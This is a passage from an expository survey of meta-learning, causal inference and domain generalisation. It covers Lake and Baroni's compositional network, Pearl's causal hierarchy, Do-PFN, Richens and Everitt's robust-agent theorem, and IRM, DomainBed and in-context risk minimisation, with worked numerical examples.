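Meta-learning has had its clearest successes where researchers could generate unlimited training tasks. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used it to teach a network compositional instructions, which combine known words in new ways. In a small language they invented, "dax" meant a red circle and adding "fep" repeated a circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. Twenty-five people studied 14 instructions with their meanings and then interpreted 10 new ones, some longer than any they had studied.

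The network was a transformer with 1.4 million weights, small by current standards. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, so a word that meant "red" in one episode might mean "repeat" in the next. The network therefore had to work out meanings from each episode's examples instead of memorising them. When tested on the language that people had learned, which was not in its training data, it answered correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for people. It also made similar mistakes, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers.

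SCAN is an established test of turning commands into sequences of actions. The word "jump" appears only on its own in the training data, but the test uses it in phrases such as "jump around right twice". A network with ordinary training got 99.27 per cent of these phrases wrong, while the same type of network trained with meta-learning got 0.22 per cent wrong.

A researcher can also write the prior down first and generate tasks from it. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023; journal version 2025) does this with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The rule "one or more copies of AB", for example, gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. An existing Bayesian model learned such languages from very few strings because its prior favoured rules with short definitions. McCoy and Griffiths sampled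 thousands of languages from that prior and used them to find starting weights for an LSTM network.

They then tested the network on 56 languages it had not met. It learned almost as much from a given number of strings as the Bayesian model did, while an identical network without the special starting weights needed about ten times as many. The network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days. The network was therefore fast enough to train on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, far more data than the Bayesian model could handle. After this training, it did better than a standard network at recursion (phrases inside phrases of the same kind) and at priming, in which a structure becomes easier to predict after it has just occurred.

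TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is the most practical example. It predicts a missing column in small tables, such as a diagnosis from a few hundred patient records. Its designers trained a transformer to fill in hidden values in about 100 million artificial tables, which they generated from random networks of causes and effects. Given a real table, the transformer learns in context from the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels in the others. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods did after four hours of tuning. Its prior is the program that generated the artificial tables, so its designers can inspect and change their assumptions in that program.

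### Tasks unlike the training tasks

A prior learned from earlier tasks may cover only tasks of that kind. Lake and Baroni's network was nearly perfect at using "jump" in new phrases, but it got every item wrong on the SCAN test that required longer action sequences than those in training. It also failed completely on three new sentence structures in a second test. Lake and Baroni accept that the questions within a task may differ from its examples, but the task itself has to resemble the training tasks. They suggest that a better choice of training tasks could teach a network to handle longer sequences, since theirs did handle longer answers in the invented language.

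*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible failure in McCoy and Griffiths's network. One of the 56 languages consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As each, the network had a perfect score, but the score was based on only the 25 most frequent strings, most of which are short. When Well and colleagues tested strings with up to 1,000 As, the network correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 As, but not beyond that. With 100,000 training strings, the limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian model had found the rule itself, which works for any number of As.

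Going from 16 to 38 is extrapolation, more than one would expect from memorisation alone. But the network had learned a tendency to count approximately, whereas the prior that generated its training tasks favoured exact rules.

Well and colleagues also deny that good starting weights are a prior. When the network learns a new language, training reduces its error on the strings, and nothing keeps the weights near their starting values. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued training, the loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training. Starting weights are still an inductive bias, but their influence, unlike a true prior's, fades with further training even when the learner sees no new evidence.

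Training across tasks can make a language model worse at new ones. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using examples with Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights. They took the tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of text problems, and kept some types of task out of training.

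| Method | Accuracy on familiar task types | Accuracy on new task types |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no extra training | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| Model states a rule first, no extra training | 30.0% | 38.3% |
| Training across tasks to answer directly | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| Training across tasks to state a rule first | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Training the model to answer directly cut its accuracy on new types of task almost in half. In the most successful method, the model is given the examples but not the question, and writes a general rule and a procedure. A second copy with fixed weights applies them to the question, and training rewards the first copy according to how much its rule helped. Copying the nearest example doesn't help, because the rule has to work for questions the first copy wasn't given. What a network learns from many tasks therefore depends on what the training rewards as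 well as on how varied the tasks are.

The gain was about ten points on new task types and 35 points on familiar ones, roughly as the objection predicts. Gemini-3-flash, a much stronger commercial model, scored 84 per cent on the new types with only examples in its prompt. Broad pretraining seems to have given it a prior that already covers these tasks.

### What ARC-AGI-3 scores show about priors

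As models train on ever more of what people have written, it becomes harder to find tasks that are new to them. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to solve this with newly invented puzzles that need only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can be counted. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

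These scores show that AI systems can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, but they are much weaker evidence of where that ability comes from. A high score could reflect a broad prior from pretraining, practice on similar games during later training, or a lot of computation spent testing guesses. The same model gained almost 30 points when the software around it changed, so the score measures the whole system, including whatever its engineers knew about the test.

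Success on a test with one correct answer shows only that the learner's prior agreed with the designer's on that item. To find out what the prior is, a researcher needs questions on which the evidence allows several answers. Lake and Baroni did this by asking 29 people to guess the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Seventeen gave answers that followed the same three preferences: one colour for each word, colours in the order of the words, and a different meaning for every instruction.

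Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, automated the search for a network's inductive biases. A second network generates a rule and labels some data with it, the learner under study trains on about 30 of the labelled points, and the second network then adjusts its rule to reduce the learner's errors on the remaining points. The rules that emerge are the ones the learner generalises most easily. The method correctly identified the biases of simple learners that mathematicians had already analysed. It retrains the learner from scratch at every step, which takes little computation for the small circuits in the study but would take a great deal for a large language model.

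## What observational data cannot settle about causes

More data can often make up for a poor prior, as in the number game, where two examples overturned a preference for "even". But more data alone can't settle many questions about cause and effect. If nobody has intervened in a system, several causal explanations can fit the data equally well, however much there is.

### One table, three explanations

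Suppose researchers ask many people whether they take a certain supplement (X) and whether they sleep well (Y). Half say yes to each question, and 90 per cent give the same answer to both.

| | Sleeps well (Y = 1) | Sleeps badly (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the supplement (X = 1) | 45% | 5% |
| Does not take it (X = 0) | 5% | 45% |

At least three explanations produce exactly this table:

- **X causes Y.** People take the supplement or not as if by the toss of a coin, and Y then matches X with probability 0.9.
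- **Y causes X.** Half of all people sleep well for unrelated reasons. Good sleepers tend to keep up healthy routines, so X matches Y with probability 0.9.
- **A hidden cause drives both.** Half of all people have a relaxed job. They all take the supplement and nobody else does, while Y matches the type of job with probability 0.9. The supplement has no effect.

The explanations differ once somebody intervenes, for example by giving everyone the supplement.

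| Explanation | Probability that Y = 1 among people who chose X = 1 | Probability that Y = 1 if someone sets X to 1 | Probability that X = 1 if someone sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden cause | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Any given set of survey answers is equally probable under all three explanations, so by Bayes' rule a bigger survey doesn't change their relative odds. A small experiment is far more informative. If a researcher gives the supplement to 20 people chosen at random and 18 sleep well, the result is about 1,600 times as probable if X causes Y as under either of the other explanations. Someone who only reads a report of this experiment learns passively, but still from interventional data.

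An intervention is also a distribution shift. A learner that predicts good sleep for everyone who takes the supplement, and bad sleep for everyone else, is wrong 10 per cent of the time in the survey. When a doctor instead hands out the supplement by tossing a coin, the error rate stays at 10 per cent if the supplement causes good sleep, but rises to 50 per cent if it doesn't. The survey data can't show which will happen.

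### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

1. **Association**, written P(y | x), is about what one observation suggests about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
2. **Intervention**, written P(y | do(x)), is about what happens if someone acts. A shop's sales records can't show what doubling the price would do, because earlier price rises may have happened under different market conditions.
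3. **Counterfactuals** are about what would have happened to a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient's headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the levels using a structural causal model, in which each observed variable is a function of other variables and unobserved background factors. Running the functions unchanged produces observational data. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. A counterfactual keeps a patient's background factors fixed and runs both the original and the altered functions.

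A medical example shows how much the levels can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills everyone else. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and 95 per cent of them do. Doctors give the drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 per cent of those without.

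- At the level of association, the drug looks good: 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated ones.
- At the level of intervention, it looks bad: 25 per cent would survive if everyone took it and 40 per cent if nobody did.
- At the counterfactual level, only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug.

No experiment can measure the last figure directly, because nobody can treat a patient who has already died. Even a perfect trial can leave such questions unanswered. Suppose half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may affect nobody's survival, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who died after treatment would have died without it in the first case but lived in the second.

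### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues turned Pearl's rule into a theorem with three premises:

1. There are finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values.
2. There are no cycles, so no variable affects itself by way of others.
3. The analyst rules out no structural causal model of these variables, whatever its functions and hidden factors.

The theorem states that, for almost every such model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The result holds for every such model when the two levels are association and intervention.

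The proof of this last claim takes any model and builds a second one with the same observational frequencies but different effects. If an observed variable affects another in the first model, the second model instead has a single hidden factor that sets every observed variable, and none of those variables affects another. The relaxed job explains the supplement data in the same way.

Even if no observed variable affects another in one causal model, a rival model that fits the same records can contain such an effect. For example, suppose a treatment would save a quarter of all patients, but none of them choose to take it. If half of the treated and half of the untreated patients survive, the treatment appears useless, yet giving it to everyone would raise survival to 75 per cent.

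Like the counting argument about labels, this theorem about causes shows that a learner which rules nothing out cannot get beyond its observations. The theorem needs only one rival model to exist, so it avoids the counting argument's most disputed premise, that all possibilities carry equal weight. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible, because an analyst who accepts further assumptions gives up the third premise.

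### Assumptions that make an effect computable

The most useful assumption is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the supplement example, if an analyst knows that the only arrow runs from X to Y and that there is no hidden common cause, they can read the effect of setting X to 1 from the table as 0.9. If the only arrow runs from Y to X, the same table gives 0.5.

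If the graph is known and no hidden factor affects more than one observed variable, observational data are enough to compute every intervention's effect. For a single treatment x and outcome y, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z),

where z stands for the values of all the observed variables that x does not affect. In the medical example, z is blood pressure.

| Group | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without the drug |
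|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Average, weighted by share of all patients | | 25% | 40% |

The formula recovers the true effects without an experiment. The raw survival rates were misleading because most treated patients had high blood pressure. The formula corrects for this by weighting each blood-pressure group by its share of the whole population. It works here, even though hidden resistance affects both blood pressure and survival, because the doctors chose treatments by blood pressure alone. Within each group, therefore, nothing hidden affects both the treatment and the outcome.

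If the doctors had also noticed signs of resistance and left them out of the records, the formula could have given the wrong answer, and no one could have detected the mistake from the records. Pearl points out that a graph of the same shape is compatible with any data on its three variables, so the answer depends entirely on the assumptions.

With a hidden common cause, even a correct graph may not be enough to determine an intervention's effect from observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models with the same graph and observational frequencies, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) worked out exactly which causal questions have a computable answer in graphical models.

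An analyst who doesn't know the causal graph can sometimes recover part of it from observational data. This usually requires an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly. Faithfulness doesn't help with the supplement, because all three explanations satisfy it.

### Causal assumptions in a prior

An analyst who is unsure of the graph can spread a prior over many possible graphs. TabPFN learned its prior from artificial tables. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, extended this method to interventions. Each round of training has four steps:

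1. Draw a random causal model, with its graph, functions and noise.
2. Generate a table of observational data from the model.
3. Intervene on the treatment in the same model and record the outcomes.
4. Train a transformer to predict these outcomes from the observational table and each case's features before treatment.

After training on millions of such models, the network can predict the result of an intervention from a new table of observational data without being given the causal graph.

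In the supplement example, the best prediction such a network can make depends on its prior. If the prior gives each of the three explanations a probability of one third, the best prediction for setting X to 1 is that Y equals 1 with probability 0.63. If the prior gives 90 per cent to "X causes Y", the best prediction is 0.86. Enlarging the survey changes neither figure. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training method optimises for the best approximation relative to the prior, but they note that this does not make every causal effect computable.

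The tests covered six kinds of causal structure, with 100 artificial datasets for each. The network did about as well as methods that received the true causal graph. A similar network trained on the same causal models, but only to predict ordinary observations, did significantly worse, so the simulated interventions helped. When a hidden common cause made the effect impossible to compute, the network predicted a wide range of possible outcomes, and the range was about as wide as it should have been.

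The evidence from real data is much weaker. Robertson and colleagues used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions, but simulated the "true" effects from widely accepted causal graphs. They acknowledge that the method depends on how well its prior matches the real world. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes "prior-induced confounding bias", in which a mismatch between the two distorts the estimated effects.

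Causal prior-data fitted networks differ mainly in the causal structures their priors allow, according to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026). Do-PFN's prior includes models whose effects cannot be computed from observational data alone. A narrower prior can give more precise answers, but they are valid only if the real data satisfy its assumptions. *Joint Learning* also proposes training on simulated people, using each person's outcomes both with and without treatment. No experiment on real people can supply such pairs. Subtracting one outcome from the other cancels the noise they share, so the network can learn the effect from fewer cases.

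A network can predict effects well without showing which causal structure it relied on. *DCD-PFN* (2026) criticises Do-PFN and similar models for this, and uses the same general approach to find the structure itself.

### Is text observational data?

In 2018 Pearl concluded from the three levels that any machine learning system that optimises some property of its data "while making no reference to the world outside the data" remains at the level of association, however sophisticated its objective.

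This goes further than the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what anyone can infer from observational data. Much of what machines train on is not observational. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply to Pearl in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data is "not necessarily strictly observational". Experimental results in a scientific article are still experimental data for someone who only reads the article. The internet contains many such articles, as well as records of programmers changing one line of code at a time to find a fault. One sentence about the 20-person supplement trial would be more informative about the supplement's effect than any number of survey answers.

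Pearl has since accepted this point. He told Amstat News in 2023 that the restrictions no longer hold for systems trained on text, because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games which of two moves works better, but in Pearl's view it cannot infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or the combined effect of two interventions tried only separately.

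Pearl and Lampinen et al. now agree that text can contain causal information. It is less clear whether a learner can do more than repeat this information, for example by working out the causes in a system that nobody has described.

### An agent that learned to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with an artificial system of five variables, A to E. In each episode, a program generated a new causal graph with new link strengths. The player first explored for five moves, each of which set one variable to 4 or −4 and showed how all five variables responded. The program then named a target variable, and the player had to make its value as high as possible.

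An expert program set each variable in turn, worked out the graph from the results and chose the best move. The learner was a transformer that never acted during training. It trained only on records of the expert's play, learning to predict the expert's next move.

In all 1,277 graph structures used for training, D had no effect on E, either directly or through other variables. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent, now choosing its own actions, achieved close to the highest possible reward by finding and using a causal link that was absent from all its training data.

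The agent might have done this by following a simple rule, such as repeating whichever exploratory move had left the target highest. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's moves with those chosen by this rule, by one based on the largest change in the target, and by two methods based on correlations. The agent's moves matched the expert's strategy significantly more often than they matched any of these alternatives.

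This is possible because the task has two parts, exploring and then acting on the results. The expert always explores in nearly the same way, so the agent can easily imitate it. Once the agent has set every variable, its context contains all the information it needs, and it only has to apply a general rule for choosing a move from the results. The agent's weights store this method for finding causes, and it learns the facts about the new graph from its own experiments.

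When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the exploratory moves with passive observation of the same system, in both training and testing, the agent did much worse, as the causal hierarchy theorem would predict. The experiment refutes the idea that a passively trained system can never reason about interventions, but it does not show that observation can replace intervention.

The agent also generalised less well to new links when it was trained on 428 graph structures instead of 1,277, and it did poorly with 195. Raventós and colleagues found a similar dependence on the number of training tasks. In a version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five were relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on those five, even in combinations it had never seen tested.

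Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs were small and had no cycles, and that their agent had few possible actions and was built for a fixed number of variables. They do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that it removes confounding. The agent also learned from unlimited games by an expert who tested everything in order, whereas ordinary text rarely reports experiments so completely.

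### Are language models "causal parrots"?

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposing view, arguing that large language models cannot be causal. A model that correctly answers that altitude affects temperature may do so because its training text says so. The paper conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the text contains such correlations between causal facts, which the models then recite. In the paper's tests, the models of the time were unreliable even at reciting.

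This predicts that a language model will do well on familiar causal relations and fail on new ones. The five-variable agent does not fit that pattern, but it was a small network trained for one task. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. It played a text game that required experimenting to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. After four worked examples covering two of these features, it could also identify the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

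The ARC-AGI-3 games now provide much stronger evidence than the 2022 results from Chinchilla, because a player has to act to find out what its actions do. A system that could only recite causal facts from its training text would not do as well on these games as GPT-6.2 Astra did, so the parrot view now looks wrong as a prediction about what language models can do.

However, GPT-6.2 Astra's score does not prove that Lampinen and colleagues are right about passive learning, because the model may have learned to experiment during later training in which it acted and earned rewards. The score also does not bear on Pearl's original point about observational data, because the player can intervene in the games.

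A more direct test would give a model the supplement table with invented names for X and Y. The correct answer would be that the table does not determine the effect of X, however good the model is. With the real names as context, the model could draw on trials of similar supplements in its training data, so its answer would rest on other people's experiments. If the researcher let the model run experiments on the invented variables, any improvement in its answers could not come from recalling earlier results.

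### What an agent must know to cope with every shift

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions under a wide range of distribution shifts.

The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible. The shifts are changes to variables that ignore the values of all the others, such as setting a variable to 1 or adding 5 to it, and random mixtures of such changes. The theorem has three further conditions:

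- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so some shifts change it.
- The agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here, it would also need if it had to find out for itself.

For almost all tasks of this kind, knowing the best decision under each of these shifts is enough to reconstruct the whole causal model of the variables that affect the utility. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision under any of the shifts.

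A bet on the supplement example shows how the reconstruction works. An agent wins a fixed sum for correctly guessing whether Y will be 1 or 0, and must guess before seeing X. It learns that someone will set X to 1 with probability q and will otherwise set Y to 0. If X causes Y, then Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 × q, so the agent should switch to guessing 1 once q exceeds about 0.56. Under the other two explanations the probability is 0.5 × q, so guessing 1 is never better. By varying q and watching when the guess changes, an outsider can infer how strongly X affects Y.

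Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To assess the patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge.

The theorem supports Pearl's view that robust decisions require causal knowledge, but it does not restrict how an agent acquires that knowledge. An agent can learn a causal model from text if the text contains enough information to determine the model. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the model, no agent can learn it from them, so no agent trained on them can be robust to all these shifts.

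The theorem applies only to agents that cope with an enormous range of shifts, including changes to variables they can't observe. Nobody has shown that any language model can do this. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the causal model, and one that succeeds only within its training distribution may have learned none of it, like the transformer that predicted orbits without learning the force. The proof also doesn't cover tasks in which the agent's actions change its environment, such as the five-variable experiment and the ARC-AGI-3 games, although Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to them.

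Richens and Everitt note that unlabelled data from a new environment can sometimes supply the missing causal information, so the learner does not always have to run an experiment or read about one. Suppose that a town bans night-time traffic, which raises the share of good sleepers from 50 to 80 per cent and has no direct effect on anything else in the example. If Y causes X, the share of people who take the supplement should rise from 50 to 74 per cent. Under the other two explanations, it should stay at 50 per cent. A pharmacist's sales figures could therefore show whether sleep affects supplement use, even without data on how customers slept.

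## Unlabelled examples as context about a new environment

Unlabelled data from a new environment, such as the pharmacist's sales figures, can show how it differs from the environments in the training data. Domain generalisation is the problem of training on data from several environments and predicting in another that supplied no training data. For example, a company might train a tumour detector on labelled images from four hospitals and sell it to a fifth. Researchers have tried two opposite strategies: discarding whatever varies between environments, and working out what the new environment is like and adapting to it.

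Both strategies need assumptions, as does OOD generalisation in general, a point Arjovsky (2019) stresses in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. Researchers usually aim for a low loss in the worst environment, whereas ERM minimises the average loss across environments. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. The first errs in 30 per cent of cases in every environment. The second never errs in half of the environments but errs in 50 per cent of cases in the rest, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. ERM picks the second rule because its average error is 25 per cent, even though the first rule has a lower error in the worst environment.

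### Discarding what varies

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the first strategy with photographs of cows and camels. Green pasture appears in 80 per cent of the cow photos from one country and 90 per cent of those from another. Grass predicts cows well in both countries, but the strength of the link varies, which suggests that it is spurious, and this clue is lost if the two sets of photos are mixed together.

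They also give a numerical example in which x1 varies at random with variance v, y equals x1 plus noise of variance v, and x2 equals y plus noise of variance 1. So x1 is a cause of y, and x2 is an effect. The two training environments differ only in v.

| Environment | Best weights for predicting y from both variables | Best weight for predicting y from x1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| v = 10 | 0.09 on x1, 0.91 on x2 | 1 |
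| v = 20 | 0.05 on x1, 0.95 on x2 | 1 |

ERM relies almost entirely on x2, which predicts y more accurately in both environments. If someone sets x2 to a million, the ERM rule predicts a y of more than 900,000, while the rule y = x1 gives the same prediction as before.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final rule is the best one in every training environment. Its practical version chooses the rule f that minimises the sum, over the training environments, of

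(loss of f) + λ × (slope of the loss of w × f at w = 1)².

Here w is a number that multiplies all the predictions. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the rule is penalised. λ controls how much the penalty counts. The rule y = x1 is not penalised, because rescaling its predictions would not reduce the loss in either environment.

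Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this succeeds. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and d others have a relation that varies. If the features combine linearly and data are unlimited, IRM finds the right rule when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, it relies on the varying features, and some rule that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the right one. The requirement of more than d environments is hard to meet for photographs, because their backgrounds can vary in far more ways than a researcher has environments. In the non-linear case, a rule can almost perfectly satisfy IRM in training and still make nearly the same predictions as ERM in an environment that is different enough.

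### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, built from seven image collections, each with several environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time and trained on the others. For the version published in 2021, they trained 58,000 networks with 14 methods.

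ERM averaged 66.6 per cent accuracy and IRM 65.4 per cent. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of a network's internal features across environments, did best, at 67.5 per cent. No method beat ERM by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. By contrast, replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one added 3.7 points.

Part of the difficulty is choosing settings such as λ without labelled data from the new environment. In Colored MNIST, one of the collections, a handwritten digit's colour predicts its label, but the strength and even the direction of the link depend on the environment. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings that did best in the training environments, IRM scored 52.0 per cent and ERM 51.5. When they chose settings using labelled data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 67.7 per cent and ERM 57.8. IRM can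 therefore help on this task, but choosing settings by their performance in the training environments favours those that let the network use colour. The choice of settings also depends on an assumption about the new environment, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a way to choose them.

They also note that their result covers only particular networks and datasets, and that several methods can match ERM because setting a hyperparameter to zero turns them into ERM. They question whether some of the tasks, such as recognising cartoons after training on realistic pictures, are possible at all.

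ERM has remained hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls this a "persistent puzzle" and cites a study in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned ERM, outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no alternative to ERM was significantly better overall on movement data from phones, and that several were significantly worse in one of the two test settings.

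Claims of progress often depend on how the researchers ran the comparison. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports better results than ERM on DomainBed's natural images, but it used data from the test environment to choose its settings. Even CORAL's small lead is fragile. It originally beat ERM by 1.5 points on Terra Incognita, one of the DomainBed collections, but when *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated the comparison, CORAL scored 41.6 per cent and ERM 49.0.

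Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, blame failures of domain generalisation on theories that assume many diverse environments, or even infinitely many, when real projects have only a few. Larger models may not solve the problem. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites evidence that large pretrained models often do well on domain generalisation tests because their training data already included similar images.

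### Using the inputs that came before

Gupta and colleagues argue that invariance methods remove too much information, and propose the opposite strategy, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM). Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick one training environment at random, such as one writer.
2. Draw a series of examples from it.
3. Predict the label of each example from its own input and all the earlier inputs in the series, but not their labels. Then adjust the weights to reduce the total loss.

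At test time, inputs from the new environment arrive one at a time, and the model predicts each label using the inputs seen so far as context. Its weights stay fixed, as they do when a language model learns from its prompt. Earlier methods of this kind averaged the context, which can obscure a single informative example. ICRM uses a transformer, whose attention can pick out that example.

Gupta and colleagues prove that an ideally trained model, when given no context, makes the same predictions as ERM on inputs like those in training. They also prove that with a long context from a training environment, the model's loss approaches that of the best rule for that environment, provided that the inputs reveal everything about the environment that matters for the label. Under further assumptions about how the variables depend on one another, even one earlier input reduces the expected loss, and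 each additional input reduces it further.

Their theorem about new environments assumes that the inputs with each label form a bell-shaped cluster. Suppose healthy tissue in the training hospital has an average brightness of 2 and tumours an average of 6, and a new hospital's scanner makes everything one unit brighter. Unlabelled images from the new hospital then form clusters around 3 and 7. The algorithm in the proof compares these clusters with the training hospital's and correctly treats the one at 3 as healthy.

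If the new hospital used a stain that made healthy tissue bright and tumours dark, its unlabelled images could look exactly like the training hospital's. The algorithm would then get nearly every label wrong, however long the context. The theorem therefore covers only new environments that are closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped. It shows that a suitable in-context algorithm exists, but not that a transformer will learn it.

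### How context can reveal a stable rule

ICRM adapts to each environment, so it may seem to give up on stable rules altogether. Gupta and colleagues answer with a regression in which

y = α × x1 + β × μ2 + noise,

where μ2 is the average of x2 in the environment. For example, y might be a pupil's exam result, x1 the pupil's hours of study, x2 the pupil's earlier grade and μ2 the average earlier grade at the school, which sets the pace of teaching. All the variables are measured from their overall averages, and average study hours are the same at every school. The weights α and β are the same everywhere, but no rule based on x1 and x2 alone can express this relationship.

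ERM sees only x1 and x2, so it uses the pupil's own grade as a rough guide to the school's average. Because pupils with good grades also tend to study more, this distorts the weight on study hours. ERM's weight on x1 is

α − (c × β × m) / (s1 × (s2 + m) − c²),

where s1 and s2 are the variances of x1 and x2 within a school, c is their covariance and m is the average of μ2² over the training schools. Let α, β, s1 and s2 all be 1, let c be 0.5, and let μ2 be 1 at half of the schools and −1 at the others. ERM then learns 0.71 × x1 + 0.57 × x2. The table compares its squared error, not counting the unavoidable noise, with that of two other rules. The new school has the same average grade as one of the training schools, but its pupils' study hours are five times as spread out.

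| Rule | Error at the training schools | Error at the new school |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, from x1 and x2 | 0.43 | 2.4 |
| x1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + μ2, with the average taken from context | 0 | 0 |

Discarding the varying feature x2 gives the right weight on study hours, but the rule misses the effect of the school. Given the earlier grades of enough other pupils as context, a model can estimate μ2 and use the full rule without knowing those pupils' exam results. The example makes the model's task easier because Gupta and colleagues supply the averages directly, so the model doesn't have to discover that they matter.

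### What the experiments show

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on four image collections. They also trained a version on contexts that mixed images from all the environments, to see whether grouping images by environment mattered.

| Test images | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 context images | ICRM, 100 context images | ICRM trained on mixed contexts, 100 context images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
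| Handwriting by new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Digits at new angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Photographs with new distortions | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

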